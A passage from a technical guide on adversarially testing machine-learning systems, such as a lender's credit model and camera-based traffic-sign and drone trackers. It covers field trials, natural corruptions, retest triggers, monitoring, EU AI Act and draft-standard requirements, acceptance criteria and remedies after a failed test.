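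Shortcuts in replay can affect the result. The stop-sign simulation in the 2023 study dropped detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance. A real detector may miss the sign in many frames in a row, which makes it harder for the tracking software to keep track of the sign. A more faithful replay would use the recorded detections in their original order.

The lender can follow the same sequence. It first changes the figures that enter the formula, then adds the rounding and reading errors that its document scanner typically makes. Next, it submits altered documents to a test copy of the system, with the loan officer taking part as usual. In the field trial, a few employees apply through the public website, and the payments team has a list of their names so that it doesn't send them any money.

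Field trials need written permission, a way to stop, and protection for people outside the trial. The Gmail researchers sent malware only to themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park, kept the altered signs out of sight of public roads, and told the manufacturers what they had found. The location also helped the test because no map could contain the temporary signs, so a car could recognise them only visually.

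Field trials are slow, which limits how much they can prove. Three runs past each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the changing daylight would have made the later runs hard to compare with the earlier ones. But with only three runs, an attack that fails every time could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. Together, the 28 failed combinations are strong evidence that these attacks don't work on cars in general, although three runs are too few to rule out any one combination.

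Few studies test the whole system under operating conditions. Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies they reviewed had tested attacks only on recorded data or in simulation, partly because of cost and safety. They recommend using test tracks, or setups that connect the real hardware to simulated surroundings.

Recent physical trials show that success doesn't always fall along the way:

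- *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) covered a 1:18 scale model car with a camouflage pattern designed in a simulator. The pattern fooled three groups of models 66% to 73% of the time, less than in simulation. The main reason was that the simulated scenes didn't match the physical ones.
- *Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb the stabilised camera of a drone, so that the drone followed the wrong target. This worked in 79.1% of bench and flight trials, broadly in line with the simulation. Even the failed attempts usually switched the target for a moment, so the failures seem to reflect imprecise control of the sound more than a robust drone.
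- *FlyTrap* (2025) tested printed patterns that lure a camera drone towards the person it is following. The most transferable pattern fooled other models only 18.2% of the time in the laboratory, yet the attack deceived all three consumer drones in the trial at least once.

The drone results, like the car that missed the stop sign, show that an attack that rarely succeeds against substitute models can succeed more often against the real product. Testers with access to the product should try the most promising attacks on it, even if those attacks did badly in the laboratory.

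When a physical attack fails, testers also need to find out why. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches in a simulated scene against software that plans a car's route. One planner's driving score fell by at most 3.3% with the patch, but digital attacks badly harmed the same planner's performance. The study attributes the small drop to the limits of the patch, which had to work in every scene, rather than to the planner's robustness.

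The same study shows why a test needs a harmless control. Patches with a random texture had "attack success rates" of 45% and 55% in two of the comparisons, but the driving scores barely changed. Almost any change to the scene alters a planner's output slightly, so most of the differences counted as successes didn't matter. Counting collisions or missed stops would be a better measure.

### Rain, fog and other natural changes

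Drivers encounter rain far more often than adversarial stickers, so natural failures can do more harm in total than attacks, even if each attack is far more likely to succeed. A system test needs to include both natural conditions and attacks. Testing natural conditions also provides a baseline. If the system misses about as many signs in heavy rain without an attack as with one, the attack may have added nothing.

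*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested models on simulated corruption, real photographs of objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, and drawings and cartoons. The equivalents for tables of business data are missing values, typing errors, figures in the wrong units, and records from a different year or region.

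The evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training also protects a model from natural changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), it improved the average result across many types of corruption but made results on some types much worse. At the most severe level of contrast change, the adversarially trained model was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that training against L∞ changes could greatly reduce accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs, again mainly for fog and contrast. But in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), training against L2 changes improved accuracy on every type of corruption in CIFAR-10.

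The studies used different images, budgets and measures of distance, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 55 ImageNet models. Among models of the same design, adversarial training improved resistance to attacks but lowered accuracy on most naturally shifted test sets.

They also found that adversarially trained models rely more on large shapes and less on fine detail. This may be why fog is such a problem. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog weakens the contrast between whole regions, which these models depend on.

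The link may also depend on misleading clues in the training data. If most photographs of water birds show water, a model may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* analyses this case mathematically and tests it on artificial data. Small L∞ changes during training can reduce the model's reliance on the background when the background is only a moderately reliable clue. When nearly every water bird appears on water, these changes still help if the bird is easy to recognise, but otherwise they can increase that reliance.

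*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, January 2026) compared training methods on small pictures of traffic signs. The table gives accuracy at the most severe of five levels of rain.

| Training method | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255 | 54.0% |
| AugMix, which combines standard image edits | 29.7% |
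| Adversarial, with changes limited to realistic heavy rain | 62.8% |
| Adversarial, with changes limited to realistic mild rain | 70.2% |

The last two methods use a second network that has learned what rain looks like, and search for the rain that confuses the classifier most. They did best because they trained the classifier on the kind of change it was tested on, so the result is little evidence of protection against changes that nobody anticipated. Oddly, training on mild rain worked better in heavy rain than training on heavy rain did, so a tester can't assume that the most extreme training data gives the most robust model.

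The classifiers were also overconfident after either ordinary or adversarial training. In the heaviest rain, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged more than 30 percentage points. If a system sends only uncertain cases to a person, confident errors can be missed, so the natural test should record how many of the model's errors reach human review.

Testers should also report results for each level of severity separately. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) shows that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of change becomes slightly stronger.

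*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows how separate natural and adversarial robustness can be. As the researchers narrowed the internal layers of image models, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and accuracy on clean images also fell. Adversarial robustness was low throughout, and the models that handled noise and weather best were about as easy to attack as the rest.

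Finally, attacks and natural changes can occur together, since an attacker can wait for bad weather. If a car's camera recognises a clean sign from 40 metres on a dry day but only from 15 metres in heavy rain, a sticker has to hide the sign over a much shorter distance in the rain. Repeating the strongest attacks under the worst natural conditions the system is supposed to handle would show whether those conditions make the attacks more dangerous.

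## When to test, what counts as a pass and what to do after a failure

Testing the whole system with field trials and human reviewers is too slow and expensive to repeat after every change. Smaller checks during development find many of the same problems while they are still easy to fix. If the lender discovers just before release that applicants can inflate a field nobody verifies, it has to rebuild its application process, when it could have left the field out at the design stage.

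### Checks from design to operation

| Stage | Robustness | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Write the threat model and the acceptance criteria | Choose the groups, the metric and the largest acceptable gap | Decide who needs reasons for a decision, and how exact they can be |
| Data preparation | List the data sources that outsiders can alter, and look for planted records | Count the people in each group and check their labels | Remove or justify fields that stand in for a protected attribute |
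| Training | Run a short attack on every candidate model | Compare error rates between groups for every candidate | Look for features the model shouldn't depend on |
| Release | Run adaptive attacks on the whole system | Compare groups before and after the attacks | Check that small changes don't alter the main reason for a refusal |
| Operation | Watch for attacks, and retest when something changes | Track outcomes for each group | Track which reasons the system gives most often |

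If ten steps of PGD defeat a candidate model during training, a longer attack will too, so the developers can reject it without waiting for the full test. A model that withstands this short attack could still fail the full test.

Much of this can run automatically. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) reviews MLOps, a set of practices for deploying and maintaining machine-learning models. It lists robustness, fairness and privacy among the measures a company should monitor continuously, together with accuracy and "non-regressiveness", which broadly means that an update doesn't break what used to work.

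An update can make a model less robust for one group of customers without changing its average robust accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each classify 620 of 1,000 inputs correctly under attack, but the new version gets 60 inputs wrong that the old one got right, and 60 right that the old one got wrong. Robust accuracy is still 62%, but if most of the 60 new errors affect one group, the update has harmed that group.

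### What should trigger a retest

| Change | Example at the lender | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Monthly retraining on recent loans | All three kinds of test |
| Data | Many applicants now come through a price-comparison site | All three, on the new applicants |
| Threshold | The approval score rises from 5 to 5.5 | Robustness and fairness, and the reasons given to people who are newly refused |
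| Preprocessing | A new document scanner rounds figures differently | All three, starting from the original documents |
| Use | The credit model now also sets credit limits | Everything, starting with the threat model |
| Known attack | A forum post explains which job title to enter | That attack at once, then variations on it, with results for each group |

After retraining, a quick first step is to rerun the adversarial examples saved from the last test. If they still fool the model, it has the same weakness. If they don't, the tester still has to attack the new model directly, because the saved examples were computed for the old weights.

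Small changes can also add up, so a company should compare each version with the last one it tested fully. If it compares each version only with the one before, it may never see a difference large enough to justify a full test. An expiry date on the test result, such as a year after the test, covers changes that nobody noticed.

A company that rents its model has less control. For example, the vendor of the language model behind the lender's agent may update the model without warning. The lender can ask for a fixed version in its contract and run a small set of attacks and ordinary requests every day to catch changes in behaviour.

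### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring works well for detecting unusual numbers of requests. An attacker using a method such as HopSkipJump may send hundreds of nearly identical applications. The lender can count near-duplicates from each account, although the attacker can spread them over many accounts. Monitoring can also reveal a gradual change in the applicants or a growing queue for manual review.

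A successful evasion is much harder to spot because the false application looks like a good one. Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and approves half of them. Chance alone can move the monthly approval rate by about one percentage point in either direction. If 50 people get loans by lying, the rate rises by only half a point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

Counting only the applicants who score just above the threshold works better, because people who make the smallest change that succeeds end up there. If about 200 applicants a month normally score within 0.1 above the threshold, that number can vary by about 28 by chance, so an extra 50 would stand out. An attacker who suspects such a check can exaggerate a little more to score above that range.

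Later outcomes help, but they arrive slowly and are incomplete. Some of the 50 false applicants will default, perhaps a year later. The lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an attack that gets honest applicants refused might never show up in repayment records. A random audit of the documents behind approved applications is faster. If 1% of those applications are false, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one.

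Monitoring can't measure robust accuracy, because ordinary traffic doesn't show how the model would respond to attacks that nobody tried. Fairness is easier to monitor if the lender knows each applicant's group, but small groups take longer to assess. If a group has 100 applicants a month, its approval rate can move by ten percentage points by chance.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. One example in the European Commission's *AI Act* is credit scoring that can deny people a loan, so the lender would have to comply. The Act makes an exception for models that detect financial fraud, so the bank's card model probably isn't high-risk on these grounds.

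Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, including through adversarial examples. Where appropriate, the company must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The Act doesn't set a perturbation budget, a list of attacks or a minimum robust accuracy.

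These rules don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional package of measures, adopted that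 October, to speed up the work. The law firm CMS reports that some committee members thought the measures could undermine consensus. A year later, the European Parliament counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and none on robustness or cybersecurity.

### The draft standard on cybersecurity

The most relevant standard for adversarial testing is the draft prEN 18282. The May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to help companies comply with Article 15(5). Several of its clauses cover work that the lender should be doing anyway.

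| Clause | Subject | What the lender could have ready |
|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | Measures against adversarial attacks and evasion | A list of its defences and the plan for responding to an attack |
| 11.2 | Life cycle triggers | The list of changes that require a retest |
| 11.5 | Adversarial testing, including the choice of attacks and the test design | The threat model and attack settings |
| 11.5.4 | Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge | Separate results for attackers with and without the model's parameters |
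| 11.9 | Acceptance criteria | Its thresholds, the reasons for them and the date it set them |
| 12 | Documentation | The test report |

The clauses on attacker knowledge and acceptance criteria are each under a page long, which leaves little room for thresholds specific to particular kinds of system. A lender will therefore probably have to set its own thresholds and justify them.

The draft allows a company to use an alternative when a technique isn't available for its system, as long as the company justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This would matter for certified robustness, for example, which is often infeasible for a large network.

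The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input". This could mislead testers, because some attacks, such as rewritten malware and face masks, involve large changes. The draft's definition of model evasion doesn't limit the size of the change, so a company shouldn't use the narrower definition as a reason to test only small changes.

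The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, lists 15 July as the end of the comment period in Germany. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. That date may slip, given the earlier delays, and the text can still change. A company can use the draft to prepare, but following it doesn't yet bring a presumption of compliance.

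### The missing standard on robustness

The standard for robustness in general, which would cover accidental changes, is further behind. The committee originally planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of another standard, prEN 18229, but has since split them. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 as transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4. Robustness is now Part 5. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on it began on 4 August 2026, and the page listed no draft later that month.

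It's easy to look up the wrong document. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the summary below the title is about transparency. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, also still refers to Part 2 for robustness.

The lender may not find the answer to its main question even in a finished standard. Tamponi and colleagues criticise standards for relying on arbitrary choices and failing to keep up with technical change. They propose combining general standards with rules for particular fields and a repository that experts keep up to date. This makes sense for robustness, because a budget that suits photographs doesn't apply to a table of incomes, and a list of attacks can be out of date within a year.

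### Other guidance

ETSI, another European standards body, has already published a baseline for AI security, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, a blog post by HackerOne, which sells security testing, says the baseline requires developers to test a system before release and expects the organisations that run it to test it again before deployment. The model vendor's tests would therefore not be enough for the lender's agent.

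NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, is a voluntary counterpart. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers who is responsible for what, and "map" covers the system's purpose and setting, so the threat model belongs there. "Measure" includes evaluating security, fairness and explainability, and "manage" includes deciding whether to release a system and how to switch it off. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable, so organisations that follow it must still set their own acceptance criteria.

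### Setting acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion is a threshold, fixed before testing, that a test result must meet before the model is released. It's best to derive it from the harm an attack would cause. In the card-fraud example, stolen card details cost 20 euros and a successful payment brings in 200 euros, so a thief breaks even when 10% of cards work. The bank could require that the attack succeed on at most 5% of cards, which leaves a margin in case card details get cheaper or payments get larger.

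The criterion should also state how to treat sampling error. Suppose the lender requires a robust accuracy of at least 60% and measures 62% on 1,000 applicants. The margin of error is 3 points, so the true figure could be 59%. The model passes if only the measured figure has to meet the threshold. If the whole margin has to be at or above 60%, the model fails, because it would need to score at least 63%. Either rule is defensible, but only if the lender chooses it before seeing the result.

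Setting the criteria in advance matters because a team that has spent months on a model will find reasons to accept 57%. Sometimes the reasons are good, as when the team learns during the test that the attack relied on records no applicant could submit. In that case, it should correct the test, run it again against the original threshold and report both results.

### A release decision

Before testing two models, the lender sets two criteria. Robust accuracy must be at least 60%, and it must differ by no more than 15 percentage points between two groups of applicants.

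| | Model A | Model B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 90% | – |
| Robust accuracy | 41% | 68% | At least 60% |
| Gap between groups | 12 points | 21 points | At most 15 points |
| Decision | Fails on robustness | Fails on the gap | |

The lender can't release either model. If it chose between them by averaging clean accuracy, robust accuracy and 100 minus the gap, model A would get (94 + 41 + 88) ÷ 3 = 74.3, and model B would get (90 + 68 + 79) ÷ 3 = 79. B would score higher even though its gap is 6 points over the limit.

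The average can even rank a failing model above one that passes. A third model with 87% clean accuracy, 62% robust accuracy and a gap of 14 points meets both criteria but scores 78.3, slightly less than B. The weights are also arbitrary. If the lender cares most about fairness and counts the gap three times, A scores 79.8 and B still scores 79, so A ranks above B.

Separate criteria can have loopholes too. If 75% of applicants in each group would repay a loan, a model that approves everyone has clean and robust accuracies of 75% and no gap between groups. It passes both criteria, and its average of 83.3 is higher than that of every other model here. The lender needs a third criterion, and balanced accuracy is a good choice because a model that approves everyone scores only 50% on it.

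The sample size also affects the decision. If the test covered 700 people from one group and 300 from the other, each gap has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Model A's true gap could be above 18 points, so it hasn't clearly met the limit, and model B's could be just under 15. Testing four times as many people would halve the margins. Model A's robust accuracy is so far below 60% that it would still fail with a larger sample.

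### What a combined score hides

RAISE, the scoring system from Nguyen and Do, shows the same problems on real data. It converts 21 measures to a scale on which 1 is ideal, then averages them into scores for explainability, fairness, sustainability and robustness. The total is the plain average of those four. Nguyen and Do trained three kinds of neural network to similar accuracy on each of three datasets and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the results for German credit data, with the last two rows calculated from their figures.

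| | Simple network (MLP) | Tabular ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.556 |
| Fairness | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| Sustainability | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.248 |
| Robustness | 0.914 | 0.613 | 0.817 |
| Total | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.640 |
| Total without sustainability | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.771 |
| Accuracy lost under attack | 5 points | 4 points | 1 point |

The transformer has the lowest total score but comes close to first place when sustainability is left out. Its sustainability score is low partly because RAISE scores each model relative to the most demanding one in the comparison. That model scores close to zero even if its energy use is trivial for a bank.

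The robustness row is more surprising, because the transformer lost the least accuracy under attack, yet the simple network has the best score. RAISE averages the drop in accuracy with two other measures, a version of CLEVER and the sensitivity of the model's loss to changes in the input. The ResNet lost less accuracy than the simple network, but it gets zero for sensitivity, which lowers its score to 0.613. The attack was the one-step FGSM, so a stronger attack might change the order. On hospital data, the attack didn't reduce the accuracy of any of the three models, which may mean it was too weak.

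The ranking differs on the other two datasets. The ResNet has the highest total on the US income data, at 0.868, while the simple network leads on the hospital readmissions data with 0.880, ahead of the next-highest total, 0.872. The transformer has the lowest total on both. It ranked second in fairness on the income data and last on the hospital data, so Nguyen and Do's conclusion that it excelled in fairness holds only for the credit data.

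They recommend using the four separate scores rather than the total, and say the aim is to choose the trade-off that suits the application. That is good advice, but a fairness score of 0.9 doesn't show whether any group's result is unacceptable. A lender could reasonably use a combined score to choose between models that have met every criterion, but not to offset a failure in one area with strength in another.

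### What to do after a failure

Before changing anything, the tester should check whether a real attacker could have carried out some of the successful attacks. If so, there are several possible responses.

| Response | What it helps against | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Small changes of the kind used in training | Clean accuracy and computing time | Larger or different changes |
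| Input checks | False values that someone can verify | Staff time and delays | Fields that nobody can verify |
| Rate limits | Attacks that need many attempts | Inconvenience for honest people who try again | Attackers with many accounts or a copy of the model |
| Human review | Borderline or unusual cases | Salaries and delays | Attacks on cases that nobody reviews, and reviewers' mistakes |
| Narrower use | The harm from each success | Lost business | Attacks on the remaining uses |
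| Withdrawal | Any weakness in the model | The service itself | Weaknesses in whatever replaces it |

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Instead of minimising the average loss on the original examples, it minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

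Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner maximum is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about 11 gradient calculations instead of one.

Adversarial training often causes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than it prevents on manipulated ones. Suppose it raises model A's robust accuracy from 41% to 65% but lowers its clean accuracy from 94% to 88%. On 10,000 ordinary applications a month, the lender makes 600 more mistakes. If another 100 applications are manipulated as skilfully as in the test, it makes 24 fewer mistakes on those. Retraining is then worthwhile only if a successful manipulation costs the lender at least 25 times as much as an ordinary mistake. With 1,000 manipulated applications, the threshold falls to 2.5 times. Adversarial training can also affect groups differently, so the lender would have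 to measure the gap between them again.

Some other changes to the model, such as the secret scrambling step Google added to Gmail's file classifier, require fewer resources, but each needs to be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relies on it.

Checking the inputs may be a better option for a lender. In the small credit model, 2*a* − *b* + 0.5*c* − 0.2, an applicant with a score of −0.05 can get approved by changing each figure by just over 0.014. If the lender verifies income and debt, the applicant can lie only about time in the job and has to exaggerate it by more than 0.1, about seven times as much. The formula stays the same, so honest applicants with the right documents get the same decisions as before. Self-employed people may find it harder to prove their income, so the lender should check whether verification puts some groups at a disadvantage.

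The same arithmetic shows where human review is most useful. With a budget of 0.1 on each figure, lying can raise a score by at most 0.35, so anyone who should be refused but gets approved by lying will score no more than 0.35. If a loan officer reviews every approval up to that score, the officer will see every successful manipulation within the budget. That might be too many cases to handle. Once the lender verifies income and debt, lying can add at most 0.05, and the officer has far fewer approvals to review.

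Rate limits are quick to introduce and easy to reverse, so they are useful while the lender works on a better solution. The lender can also narrow the model's use in the meantime, for example by letting it decide only on loans of up to 2,000 euros or by using it only to sort applications for staff. This reduces the damage from each attack but does not make attacks harder.

Withdrawing the model is appropriate when someone is exploiting a serious weakness and no other measure can contain it in time. The lender should decide beforehand who can switch the model off and what will replace it. The previous version may have the same weakness, so the lender should test it against the same attack before restoring it.

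For model A, input checks might raise robust accuracy above 60% without reducing clean accuracy. The lender can count them towards a pass only if its criteria apply to the whole system rather than the model alone. For model B, the lender needs to find out why one group is easier to attack. It could collect more data on that group or give the group more weight in training, then test everything again.

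Repeated testing makes it more likely that a model that should fail will pass through luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries 20 has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The final test should therefore use applicants whose records the developers haven't used in earlier rounds, and the report should give the number of versions that the company tested.

### What the report should state

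Besides the software versions and settings needed to repeat the test, a report should state:

- what the company tested, including whether it was the model alone or the whole system
- the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes
- which attacks the testers ran, and whether they designed any for this system's defences
- clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate, with the number of inputs and the margin of error for each
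- the same results for each group, and the fairness metrics before and after the attack
- how often the main reason for a decision changed when the decision did not
- how many honest users the defences block or delay
- the acceptance criteria, when the company set them, and any exceptions it made
- which attacks and conditions the test left out
- who made the release decision, what will trigger a retest, and when the result expires

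The summary can still be short. For model A, it might read: "We tested the model alone on 1,000 applications, against an attacker who knows its parameters and can change income, debt and time in the job by up to 0.1 each. It decided 94% of unaltered applications correctly, and 41% after the attack (margin of error 3 points). Our minimum, set before the test, was 60%. The gap between groups was 12 points, within our limit of 15, but the margin of error was 6.5 points, so the true gap could exceed the limit. We have not released the model."
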